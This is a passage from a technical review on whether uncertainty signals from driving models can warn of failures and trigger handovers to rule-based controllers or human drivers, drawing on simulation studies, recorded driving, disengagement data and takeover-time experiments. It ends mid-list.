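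So even the highest peaks in variance mostly came at moments that the car handled without trouble. Most of the crashes also happened outside these peaks. The 36 routes average 1.5 kilometres, so at 1.1 vehicle collisions per kilometre a full evaluation should contain about 55 collisions, and the 100 peaks can account for at most seven of them. In one collision that Wintel and colleagues describe, EnDfuser changed lanes during a right turn and hit a vehicle beside it, with no rise in variance beforehand.

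Wintel and colleagues attribute part of the spread to the unpredictability of other drivers and traffic signals, which is data uncertainty. That would explain why the peaks cluster at junctions and bends. It may also explain the extra timeouts, because some peaks occurred while the car was standing still, just before it moved off, and a rule that sets the target speed to zero at that moment keeps the car where it is.

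It is unclear how often the rule acted. According to the paper, variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames. That is fewer than seven frames, too few to change the collision rate. If the paper meant a proportion of 0.001 (0.1%), the rule could have acted on up to 700 frames. That would fit better with the finding that lower thresholds made the car brake more often and drive more slowly.

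The result also depends on which quantity the rule uses. EnDfuser gets no directions beyond the next navigation point, so its paths spread sideways there for reasons unrelated to danger. This doesn't affect the rule, which uses only the first second of each path. A rule based on the spread of whole paths might brake before many ordinary turns.

### Handing over to another controller

A car with a second, more cautious controller can switch to it instead of stopping when the first is uncertain. Choi and colleagues tested this with a mixture density network that predicted several possible headings. They placed a virtual car among vehicles recorded on US Highway 101. When the variance between the predicted headings passed a threshold, a rule-based controller took over, kept the car in its lane and matched the speed of nearby cars. The network's input was seven distances, such as the gaps to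 the nearest cars, so it was not an end-to-end driving model.

| Controller | Collisions (%), all cars / 70% of cars | Time (s), all cars / 70% of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 7.55 / 3.49 | 16.40 / 15.60 |
| Switch on variance between options | 0.00 / 0.00 | 15.83 / 15.54 |
| Switch on variance within options | 0.00 / 1.16 | 17.47 / 18.26 |
| Rule-based controller alone | 0.00 / 1.16 | 18.46 / 20.71 |

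The last row shows how the car would perform if it never used the network. In full traffic the cautious controller also had no collisions, so the switch did not make the car safer there, but it did cut the finishing time by 14%. The variance within options was a poorer trigger because it made the car almost as slow as the cautious controller, with hardly any lane changes.

The percentages fit 53 runs in full traffic and 86 in lighter traffic. If so, the switch prevented only four crashes in full traffic and three in lighter traffic. Every version of the learned controller also switched to the cautious one when the car ahead came too close, but the limit was 1.5 metres for the best version and 2.5 metres for the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using variance. Choi and colleagues also tuned the variance threshold by hand.

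Lee and colleagues (2018) used a learned threshold, which avoids tuning by hand. A conventional algorithm like the one in their simulations can take over in the next control step, but it needs its own reliable information about the road. If both controllers rely on the same detector and it misses a bus, handing over control does not help.

*GEMINUS* (2025), a more recent planner, has one neural network for all situations, several specialist networks, and a router that chooses among the specialists. When the router's uncertainty reaches a threshold, the general network drives instead. On the closed-loop Bench2Drive benchmark, the driving score rose as the threshold increased from 0, peaked at 0.5 and then fell. Switching to the general network at a moderate level of uncertainty therefore worked better than switching at any doubt or almost never switching. The best threshold was found on the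 same benchmark used to measure the benefit, so the best value for other roads is unknown.

### Learners that call an expert

Robotics researchers have used similar switches for training. In a method called DAgger, a learner controls the machine part of the time while an expert supplies the correct action in the situations that arise, and these examples are added to the training data. The learner has to make some mistakes to reach useful situations, but giving it too much control can damage the machine. AdaRIP, the planner that calls an expert in unfamiliar scenes, applies the same idea while driving.

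Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the learner act only if it passes two tests. Its action must be close to the expert's (the discrepancy rule), and the variance across an ensemble must be low (the doubt rule):

$$\lVert \bar a - a_{\text{expert}}\rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_a^2 \le \chi$$

Only the doubt rule could work in a car without an expert on board, so its performance by itself is of most interest. Menda and colleagues compared the rules on a simulated pendulum, letting the learner act in the same total area of situations under each rule. The doubt rule kept the learner close to situations it had seen. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous situations where it happened to agree with the expert. On a simulated running robot with six control outputs, the doubt rule again produced a better learner for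 the same loss in the combined performance of learner and expert.

These experiments support variance as a measure of unfamiliarity, which Menda and colleagues then use as a stand-in for danger. They acknowledge that this step is weak. It works if experts normally keep well away from danger, but some tasks require them to pass close to it, and the doubt rule allows any error in a familiar place. They give no method for choosing the thresholds. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses the two rules together as its baseline.

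*TakeAD* (2025) switches control based only on the discrepancy between the model's steering and an expert's. It runs an end-to-end driving model on difficult CARLA routes and gives the expert control for two seconds whenever the two steering values differ by more than 0.2. The recordings then serve as training data. This works in a simulator, where an expert can steer in parallel all the time, but it could not trigger a takeover request on the road, because the car would need the human's steering input before it could decide whether to make the request.

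*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses situations that are familiar but dangerous. On a road, an example might be a narrow gap between parked cars, which a driving model has seen hundreds of times and can still misjudge. The paper's robot calls a human if the ensemble variance is high or if a second network predicts a low chance of completing the task. In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it onto a peg. With human help available, the full method succeeded in all 20 trials, the version that used only variance in 18, and the version that used only predicted risk in 12. Each version had also trained with its own rule, so the robots differed in skill as well as in when they called for help. The full method took 21.3 human actions per successful trial, compared with 9.8 for variance alone.

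Hoque and colleagues also ran a user study in which ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and made 7.9 requests for help. With SafeDAgger, an older method that asks for help when it predicts a large discrepancy, they completed 3.0 tasks and made 22.1 requests. Fewer, better-timed requests left people more able to help. But the robot arms could sit idle until someone was free, as they sometimes did, whereas a moving car has to keep driving or stop.

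### Design choices in a takeover switch

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the threshold after watching the system drive. Hoque and colleagues instead set it according to how much help a person can give. If a person can help 1% of the time, the threshold is the level that the signal exceeded in 1% of the situations already visited. In their test, variance triggered a switch in 1.15% of steps and the predicted-risk signal did so in 0.79%, both close to the target. This method makes the workload predictable in familiar conditions, but it does not control how many failures the switch misses. A rate of 1% would also be far too high for a car, since it allows 36 flagged seconds an hour.

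Smoothing the signal over time removes brief spikes but delays the warning. One simple method is a running average in which each new frame contributes a tenth and the previous average nine-tenths. Suppose the signal normally sits at 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If a harmless glitch raises the signal to 1 for one frame, the average reaches only 0.1 and stays below the threshold. If the signal jumps to 1 and stays there, the average crosses the threshold on the seventh frame. At 30 frames a second, the delay is 0.23 seconds, or about 6.5 metres at 100 km/h. The warnings in CARLA and EnDfuser's braking rule react to single frames, which avoids the delay but makes them vulnerable to glitches. *SAH-Drive* (2025) uses two timescales in the unit that switches between its rule-based and learned planners, although its trigger is not variance.

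A switch with one threshold can also flicker. If the threshold is 0.4 and the signal runs 0.42, 0.39, 0.41, 0.38, control switches on every frame. The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for returning control to the model than for giving it to the human. Hoque and colleagues give the human control when predicted risk is in its top 1%, but return it to the robot only when the risk is below its median and the robot's action is close to the human's. A car could do the same if its driving model kept running in the background while the human drove.

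The benefit of fewer, longer interventions depends on the cost of switching. Hoque and colleagues write the burden on the human as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where C is the number of handovers, L is the time lost in switching back and forth, and I is the length of each intervention. If L is 5 seconds, ten interventions of 2 seconds cost 70 seconds, while two of 10 seconds cost 30, although the human is in control for 20 seconds in both cases. The drawback is that the human sometimes drives for longer than necessary.

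Slowing down is the least disruptive response to a false alarm. A car that drops from 50 to 40 km/h for five seconds arrives about one second later. If the alarm is real, slowing gives the car or its driver more time to react and reduces the force of a crash, but the car is still heading for the obstacle. It therefore makes sense to slow the car at a sensitive threshold, as Michelmore and colleagues do with their mildest warning, and to reserve stronger responses for lower confidence.

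Stopping prevents a collision with something ahead if the warning comes early enough. It does little to prevent another vehicle from hitting the car from the side, and it can leave the car standing in a junction. Guan and colleagues warn that too-frequent emergency braking can make the ride uncomfortable and increase the risk of rear-end collisions. On Longest6, the extra timeouts cancelled the benefit of fewer crashes. A cautious second controller avoids many needless stops, but it must be able to drive safely itself.

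A human driver may understand a scene that neither program can handle, but needs time before acting, and the car still needs a safe plan during that time. The strongest warning in the CARLA test therefore triggers braking and a request to the human at the same time. If nobody responds, the car has already begun its fallback, but every false alarm at that level causes an unnecessary stop.

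## Recorded driving on real roads

Researchers cannot let cars crash on public roads to test whether the driving model's predictive variance rises beforehand, so they use other events as substitutes for crashes. Some studies count a failure when the model's output differs too much from what the human driver did in the same scene. Others count takeovers, when the human driver takes control from the model. Both are common in recorded driving, but neither always means the car was in danger.

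### Departures from human driving

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained one network to predict the failures of another and compared it with Monte Carlo dropout. Their driving model receives four camera frames, taken a quarter of a second apart, along with the recent speed and steering. It outputs a speed S and a steering-wheel angle A. A moment counts as a failure if either output is too far from the human's:

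$$|A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{human}}|\ge T_a \quad\text{or}\quad |S_{\text{model}}-S_{\text{human}}|\ge T_s$$

They used three definitions of failure, with limits on steering and speed errors of 5 degrees and 2 km/h, 7 degrees and 3 km/h, and 10 degrees and 5 km/h. If the human turns the wheel by 30 degrees and the model by 22, the gap of 8 degrees is a failure under the 5-degree and 7-degree limits but not under the 10-degree one. The failure predictor had to estimate whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

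Hecker and colleagues split about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part. They then ran the trained model on the second part, marked where it departed from what the human driver did, and trained the predictor on those marks. They used the third part for testing. The predictor needed its own sequences because a driving model makes fewer errors on the data it was trained on than on new data.

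The test ranked the scenes by predicted risk, gave the riskiest to the human and counted the failures this avoided. Repeating the count for different shares of human driving gives a curve, much like the error-retention curves in the Shifts benchmark. The human never fails in this test, because the human's driving counts as correct. The baseline is a rule that hands over control at regular intervals. If the human drives 25% of the time, that rule should avoid about 25% of the failures.

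The table shows the gain in safety over regular handovers, in percent.

| Share of human driving | Strict (5°, 2 km/h) | Medium (7°, 3 km/h) | Loose (10°, 5 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 23.1 | 52.5 |
| 25% | 19.0 | 64.7 | 153.7 |
| 40% | 34.9 | 116.2 | 349.9 |

Hecker and colleagues do not give a formula for the gain. It cannot refer to the number of failures avoided, because a gain of 349.9% at 40% human driving would then mean avoiding 180% of the failures. The figures do make sense as a comparison of the failures that remain:

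$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{failures left by regular handovers}}{\text{failures left by the predictor}} - 1$$

With 25% human driving, regular handovers leave about 75% of the failures. Under the loose definition, the predictor's gain of 153.7% means that it leaves 75 / 2.537, or about 30%, and so avoids 70%. By the same calculation, it avoids 54% under the medium definition and 37% under the strict one. Hecker and colleagues suggest that noise in the recorded driving matters more when the limits are tight. The model's average steering error was 3.66 degrees, so many failures under the strict definition were probably errors only slightly larger than usual.

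The trained predictor also beat dropout under all three definitions, although the paper shows this comparison only as curves. The predictor was helped by its training, which used about 50,000 sequences with the failures marked and targeted the same quantity that the test measured. Dropout used no examples of failure, and it measured the spread of answers for the current moment, not the next two seconds. The result is still relevant to carmakers, because they would have such recordings. Xiong and colleagues later found that their trained monitor also beat every variance score on recorded city scenes.

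Junctions may explain part of the difference. The driving model failed most often there, partly because it had no information about the route. Not knowing which way the driver will go is data uncertainty, which dropout is not designed to measure. A trained predictor can learn that the model often departs from the human's driving at junctions, whatever the cause.

The test counts a failure if the human turned left and the model steered straight on, even when both were safe. This makes the predictor's success less impressive, because some of the 25% of driving time given to the human may have gone to junctions where the model needed a route instruction rather than a driver. That share is also large, at 15 minutes of manual driving in every hour. The test was open-loop and treated each handover as instantaneous.

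### A different form of dropout

Ordinary dropout may be a weak method to compare against because it removes little information from the early layers of image networks. These layers produce feature maps, which are grids that show where in the image a certain pattern appears. Ordinary dropout switches off single cells at random, but neighbouring cells often hold nearly the same information. Spatial dropout switches off whole feature maps instead.

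*Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* compared spatial dropout with ordinary dropout on more than seven hours of driving in a Toyota Prius, over a range of roads and weather. The network predicted the inverse of the turning radius from one camera image, as PilotNet did. Spatial dropout scored 1.74 and ordinary dropout 2.67 on a measure that penalises high error combined with low uncertainty, the pattern of a silent failure. Lower scores are better. The networks also ran in real time on the car's computer.

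Either better warnings or smaller errors would lower the score, so it cannot show which of the two spatial dropout produced. The paper reports that uncertainty rose on tight turns, which were rare in the training data. This fits the theory that sparse data cause disagreement. But a monitor that responds mainly to tight turns would add little to a rule based on the steering angle, and would raise an alarm on many bends that the car handles well.

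The paper also proposes a controller that mixes the human's steering with the network's according to the uncertainty. This could avoid an abrupt switch, but the human would have to keep steering. The paper reports no road test of this controller.

### Learning from disengagements

A disengagement occurs when either the driver or the car switches off automated driving. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) used disengagements to test a warning for Tesla's Autopilot, whose internal calculations they could not access. They ran a second, end-to-end network alongside Autopilot and treated a large difference between the two systems' steering angles as a warning. This is similar to a two-member deep ensemble, except that the members have different designs.

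The second network learned from 420 hours of automated driving by 16 Teslas. The dataset contained about 6,500 disengagements, some of which human annotators had labelled as challenging. Disagreement between the two systems predicted 90.4% of these challenging cases. That figure is a recall, so its value for a takeover switch depends on the number of false alarms. Fridman and colleagues also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where a screen showed both steering commands and notified the driver when they disagreed. This demonstration was close to the proposed warning in a real car, but it did not measure whether drivers benefited.

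The second network was trained on data from periods when Autopilot kept the car in its lane, so it may have learned some of Autopilot's habits and may share some of its mistakes. Fridman and colleagues show how common shared mistakes can be with an example from image recognition. Two classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, disagreed on 23.3% of the images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and those images included 57.6% of ResNet-50's errors. For the other 42% of its errors, both networks gave the same wrong answer.

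In his doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) argues that a predictor trained on past failures can, in principle, detect shared and confident errors too. A recorded failure counts as a failure however confident the driving system was, so the predictor can learn from cases that an uncertainty estimate missed. Kuhn calls failure prediction and uncertainty estimation complementary.

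Kuhn used six months of test drives around Munich by BMW's prototype automated cars, with a safety driver at the wheel. The drives included 2,549 disengagements. The predictor's task was to distinguish the ten seconds before each disengagement from an equal number of ten-second sequences drawn at random from undisturbed driving. It did not use the prototype's internal calculations, so the method would also work for an end-to-end driving model.

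| Input to the predictor | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering angle, accelerations and rate of turn | 78.8 |
| Planned paths | 79.6 |
| Camera images | 85.1 |
| All three combined | 89.1 |

The image version subtracts frames taken one second apart, which removes most of the unchanging background and leaves moving or approaching objects, such as a car cutting in at a junction. Seven seconds before a disengagement, the combined predictor detected over 86% of the failures, with a false positive rate below 15%. Hecker and colleagues tested a much shorter warning time of two seconds.

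The false positive rate is the main problem. Half of Kuhn's sequences ended in a disengagement, but ordinary driving rarely does, and a 15% false positive rate would produce nine minutes of false alarms per hour of safe driving.

Choosing the undisturbed sequences at random also made the task easier. The cars drove much faster in those sequences than before disengagements, and the predictor based on the car's motion relied on this difference. In undisturbed sequences that it mistook for coming failures, the car's average speed was about half that in sequences it classified correctly. So it was partly distinguishing slow, complicated places from open roads. A harder and more useful test would compare disengagements at junctions with uneventful drives through the same junctions.

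The car had already detected some of the failures. Kuhn included both automatic disengagements, in which a safety rule switched the system off, and manual ones, in which the safety driver stepped in. He considers the manual ones more critical because the car would otherwise have carried on. On average, the cars began to slow down about six seconds before a disengagement, so the predictor may partly have been detecting the car's own reaction.

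A trained predictor learns the failures of one particular driving model. Hecker and colleagues do not claim that theirs would work for a different model, and a software update may well remove some old failures and introduce new ones. Predictive variance has an advantage here because an updated model produces its own variance, without anyone having to collect examples of its failures first.

### Takeovers by ordinary drivers

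Safety drivers watch a prototype closely and intervene when they judge it unsafe, while owners of ordinary cars take over for many other reasons. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 162.1 hours of everyday driving by 150 people in cars with Level 2 assistance. The benchmark contains 1,793 takeovers, about one for every three minutes of assisted driving.

Wang and colleagues set two versions of a task in which a predictor receives five seconds of data and estimates whether the driver will take over within the next three. In the detection task, the predictor can use the driver's braking, accelerating and steering, which often begin before the assistance switches off. The anticipation task excludes those signals and ends each recording at least one second before the driver acts.

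The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would get a score equal to the share of positive cases, so the baseline differs between the two tasks. The false alarm rate is the number of false flags per hour of driving.

| Task | Score for guessing | Best score | Takeovers found at one false alarm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
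| Detection | 0.120 | 0.514 | 28% |
| Anticipation | 0.035 | 0.070 | 2% |

Detection therefore succeeded mostly by recognising takeovers that had already begun. Wang and colleagues tried to improve anticipation with up to 60 seconds of earlier data, video of the road and the driver, and larger networks, but no score rose above 0.070. They conclude that the available signals contain little information about a coming takeover, and suggest that data on the driver's gaze or physiology might help.

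One of these attempts used a separate network to predict how the video would develop, with a variance attached to its predictions. Adding the network's predictions, uncertainty and errors to the simplest predictor lowered the anticipation score from 0.056 to between 0.043 and 0.049. This is weak evidence against using variance to monitor driving, because the variance measured uncertainty about the coming video, not about how to steer.

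The 2% is consistent with Kuhn's 86%. A limit of one false alarm per hour allows flags on about 0.08% of three-second windows, while Kuhn's predictor could flag almost 15% of undisturbed moments. A BMW safety driver's intervention is also more likely to indicate a real problem than an owner's decision to take the wheel.

### openpilot's own predictions

Some of the cars in BATON ran openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Its driving model outputs the probability of a disengagement at five points in the near future. Wang and colleagues recovered these probabilities for 26 drives, five of which were in the test set.

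On the detection task, openpilot's probabilities scored 0.293, compared with 0.122 for guessing. A simple baseline using decision trees and summaries of the car's signals scored 0.771 on the same drives. Those five drives contained only 30 takeovers. Three of them were usable for anticipation, which is too few for a comparison.

This comparison does not test predictive variance, because openpilot's figure is a direct prediction that the assistance will switch off. A model could consistently predict one path, with little variance, and still predict that the driver would reject it.

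The baseline's inputs also included the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, so it could detect a takeover already in progress. Its higher score therefore does not show that it would have given a more useful warning. In the benchmark, 96% of the changes between manual and assisted driving came from cars in which openpilot only steered and the manufacturer's cruise control set the speed. In those cars, a driver who took over because the car braked too late was correcting the cruise control rather than openpilot.

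### Why takeovers are imperfect labels

For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected takeovers from an end-to-end driving model running in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In the raw logs, 35.8% of the takeovers involved navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% obstacle avoidance. The rest involved braking, traffic signals and other issues.

Many navigation takeovers probably do not indicate danger. In one example, the car missed a right turn on its route. Driving straight on may have been safe, and a model that is confident about its lane would not be expected to predict a high variance. Lane-change takeovers can happen because the move is dangerous or because the driver prefers a different one. Obstacle-avoidance takeovers are closest to what a safety warning needs to catch. In one, the car left too little room for a street cleaner who had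 entered its path.

Ren and colleagues point out that drivers also intervene when the model's plan is reasonable, or only after a correction should have begun. They retrained the model on the takeovers and, to compensate for late reactions, added versions of each human correction that began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. A researcher who treats the takeover time as the moment of failure, without adjusting for late reactions, could count a signal as an early warning even though it came after the model's mistake.

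Drivers often take over for reasons unrelated to an error. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers. They removed unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction, which left 6,206 (38%). If a benchmark with this mixture counted every takeover as a failure, a signal that detected all the remaining cases and no others would find only 38% of its targets.

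The recorded time is also uncertain. Among the remaining takeovers in which the driver braked or steered, 65.6% began before the assistance switched off. The danger could also keep growing after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the one ahead. They used the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

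Takeovers also don't record errors that nobody corrected. A driver may not notice a mistake, or may let it pass because the road is empty. If a monitor correctly flagged that mistake, the flag would be scored as a false alarm. BATON's 2% is therefore good evidence that ordinary takeovers are hard to predict from its signals, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous errors an uncertainty signal would catch.

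Takeovers may be easier to predict in a narrower case, when the car is approaching a vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, then used it to simulate one second of human driving from the assisted car's starting position. They compared the simulated driver with the assisted car on looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining distance, so a car closing at 10 metres per second from 50 metres away has a looming value of 0.2 per second. The more the assisted car's looming exceeded the simulated human's, the more likely a disengagement was. The study found an association and did not test an alarm, but it suggests that comparing a car's behaviour with plausible human driving can help explain some takeovers.

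### Variance in production cars

None of these studies describes a production car that uses predictive variance to warn its driver. The model in Ren and colleagues' study comes closest in what it calculates. Ten times a second, it plans 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, each with 60 points and a variance for every point. The car follows a path selected using a separate confidence score. The variances are used in training, but the paper describes no threshold on them and no warning to the driver.

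A takeover switch based on these variances would need little extra computing because the car already calculates them. But they come from a single network, so they mainly represent data uncertainty. The spread across the 32 paths could also raise false alarms wherever several routes are safe.

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) says its authors knew of no commercial driver-assistance system that took perception uncertainty into account. Openpilot did produce confidence scores for its detections, but the paper describes them as too crude to measure the extent of a deliberate attack on lane detection. The paper's method estimates both data and model uncertainty and uses them to set more cautious lane boundaries, instead of asking a driver to take over.

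Kuhn writes that automated functions in commercial systems typically switch off when a safety requirement is violated, and that these requirements can include a minimum confidence in detected objects. A car with such a requirement already uses a form of uncertainty to return control to its driver. However, a detector's confidence in an object is different from the variance of a driving model's steering or path, and it gives no warning about objects the detector missed entirely.

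The published record may also be incomplete. Kuhn notes that developers usually keep disengagement data private because it shows where their systems fail. The lack of a published example is therefore weak evidence that no carmaker uses predictive variance internally.

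## Experiments with drivers and the time a takeover needs

Most of the evidence on whether a person can take over in time comes from experiments in which a simulator or a specially equipped car appears to drive itself and researchers choose when to request a takeover. These experiments involve no driving model, but their results show how much warning time a variance signal would have to provide.

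### Average takeover times

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compiled the largest collection of such results in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

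The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures the spread among these averages, not among individual drivers. Drivers in the same condition also differ, and Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82). A takeover switch has to leave enough time for slow drivers as well as average ones. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) include an experiment with young drivers in dense traffic. The average takeover time was 3.52 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.17, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would need about 5.9 seconds. They add that takeover times are typically skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

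Part of the variation comes from how much time drivers think they have. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car displayed a 60-second countdown, and drivers took 19.8 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so a long average takeover time doesn't prove that they couldn't have responded faster.

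Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of different conditions. In its baseline case, a Level 3 car uses a sound to make an urgent takeover request while the driver does a visual task, such as watching a film, without holding a device. No other traffic affects the driver's choice. Each of the other rows changes one condition.

| Condition | Estimated average takeover time (s) |
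|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 |
| Driver holds a phone or other device | 2.71 |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 |
| Driver must take other road users into account | 2.58 |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 |
| Low urgency | 3.43 |
| Warning has no sound | 2.66 |
| Warning adds vibration to the sound | 1.80 |
| Level 2 car instead of Level 3 | 1.62 |

The effects multiply in this model. Holding a device lengthens the takeover time by 26% and other road users lengthen it by 20%, so together they raise it from a baseline of 2.15 seconds to about 3.2 seconds.

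In comparisons within single experiments, handheld devices had a larger effect, adding 1.33 seconds to the takeover time. Drivers in these comparisons also took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the warning used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, although only a few studies tested this. Age had no clear effect.

Practice also makes drivers respond faster, by about a second between their first and second takeovers in an experiment. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of the averages probably include practised responses. An owner whose car requests a takeover once or twice a year is closer to a participant taking over for the first time.

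Nearly all of these studies used simulators, where a crash has no consequences and drivers may feel less pressure to act. Liang and colleagues calculated a much shorter average takeover time, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. These drivers were probably test drivers already watching the road, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly someone reading a message would take over.

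### From the first input to stable control

Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first conscious input rather than when the hands reach the wheel, because a driver can grab the wheel without yet knowing what is ahead. Researchers usually identify this input as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, which suggests that this part of the response is largely reflexive.

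Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that even a deliberate turn of the wheel is an incomplete sign of readiness. Looking at the road, understanding it, deciding to intervene and being able to control the car develop at different rates. In Feng's example, a car asks its driver to pause a film before some roadworks, and the driver glances up and says "I'm ready," which might reflect real understanding or just politeness.

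Checks for hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are also weakly related to a safe takeover, according to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*. They cite an attempt to predict good or bad control over a three-second window. It used several physiological signals but reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall with equal weight, of only 64%.

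Sun and colleagues instead model how a driver misjudges distances, reacts to fast-approaching objects and acts with a delay. Their model updates its estimates from the driver's first steering and pedal movements. In a study with 41 drivers, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers than a version that did not update, and predicted them earlier. A car with such a model could keep correcting dangerous inputs after the handover, instead of stopping as soon as the driver steers or uses a pedal.

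If the first input is only the start of safe driving, the warning has to cover more than the takeover time. Liang and colleagues write the total as

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

where the time budget is the time from the request until the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. They took ten experiments and subtracted the takeover time from the budget that each experiment's authors had recommended. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00, for a total of about 8.7 seconds.

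This total is a rough guide because the recommended budgets ranged from 7 to 15 seconds and the experiments used different standards for what counted as enough time. Each experiment also tested only a few budgets. One tested only 10 seconds and recommended it, so it cannot show whether 8 seconds would have been enough.

Better evidence supports the view that very short time budgets make driving worse. A budget of 7 seconds is common in the literature, but an experiment by Gold and others in 2013 found that drivers had poor awareness of the situation with that much time. Drivers with 5 or 7 seconds also accelerated, braked or swerved two to three times as hard as people who had been driving manually. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fast takeover can be a sign of danger, because drivers respond fastest when they have to brake or swerve at once.

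### Takeovers in real cars

In *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023), thirty people each received four requests to take over on public roads, after five or six minutes of automated driving. They were free to do other things while the car drove. Every participant switched the automation off within 10 seconds.

For 38% of the requests, the driver was already looking at the road ahead. In 72% of cases, the driver first looked at the instrument panel, then reached for the wheel and pedals. Where the drivers were looking when the request came mattered more than how many requests they had already received. A message on the panel can therefore draw a driver's eyes away from the road when they are most needed there. A display on the windscreen might avoid some of this.

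The drives were short, and the study examined how people respond to the request rather than how well they avoid a hazard. An earlier test-track experiment, *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), included a hazard. The 48 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Some rode for 30 minutes in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver controlled it from the back seat. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary balloon car about three seconds away.

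One group received the takeover request 18 seconds before their car would reach the balloon car, and another received it 9 seconds before. A third group drove with adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver. Every driver avoided the balloon car. The 18-second group began to brake first, even before the lead car moved out of the way. The 9-second group responded slightly later than the drivers with cruise control.

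Pipkorn and colleagues chose the 9 seconds because drivers in a previous study with a similar car had needed up to 6 seconds to switch the automation off. They placed the late request 6 seconds before the obstacle came into view, and by the time it did, the drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. If the request had come when the balloon car appeared, drivers would have had 3 seconds to prepare and avoid it, and the slowest would still have been switching the automation off when they hit it.

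Pipkorn and colleagues also compared their result with a 2018 experiment by Victor and others, which used the same hazard and lasted 30 minutes as well. In that experiment, participants supervised a near-perfect assistance system that gave no warning, and about a third of them crashed. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. The comparison suggests that a clear request 9 seconds ahead is much safer than relying on drivers to notice a failure themselves, although the two groups had different instructions about whether to watch the road.

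The participants on the test track knew that they might have to take over at any time. Owners who have driven for months without a takeover request may be less prepared. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, reports that drivers in simulators seem to respond worse after longer periods of automated driving, but it is unclear how far this applies to real roads.

### Early warnings and false alarms

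Liang and colleagues describe the relation between time budget and outcome as an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time and then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond, which is dangerous.

This would be a particular problem for warnings based on predictive variance. A driver can see the reason for a takeover request at roadworks or where lane markings are missing, but sees no reason to respond when an ensemble's predictions differ on a bend that looks ordinary, even if the warning is correct. The participants on the test track did respond before they could see the hazard, but they had been told to expect requests and had not received needless ones before.

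Needless takeover requests could be common. With the strict threshold in Grewal and colleagues' simulator study, a car would raise about 3.6 false alarms an hour. The practice effect that Zhang and colleagues found might make drivers respond faster, but it comes from experiments in which drivers had a real reason to take over. After 50 requests without a visible danger, a driver may have learned that the requests are safe to ignore. The experiments above do not show which effect would be stronger.

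The best time budget also depends on speed. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that found a 7-second budget too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. They propose that the car should predict how long its current driver needs and add a buffer, rather than use a fixed budget. For this to work, the car needs enough warning of a failure to choose when to make the request, and a variance signal that rises only three seconds beforehand is too late.

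### Interfaces for silent failures

A car can also show drivers what it perceives and plans throughout the drive, so that they do not depend on a request. This might help in a silent failure, when no request comes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested the idea with 48 drivers in a simulator of a Level 2 car. Images on the windscreen gave one of four kinds of information:

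- Nothing, for comparison.
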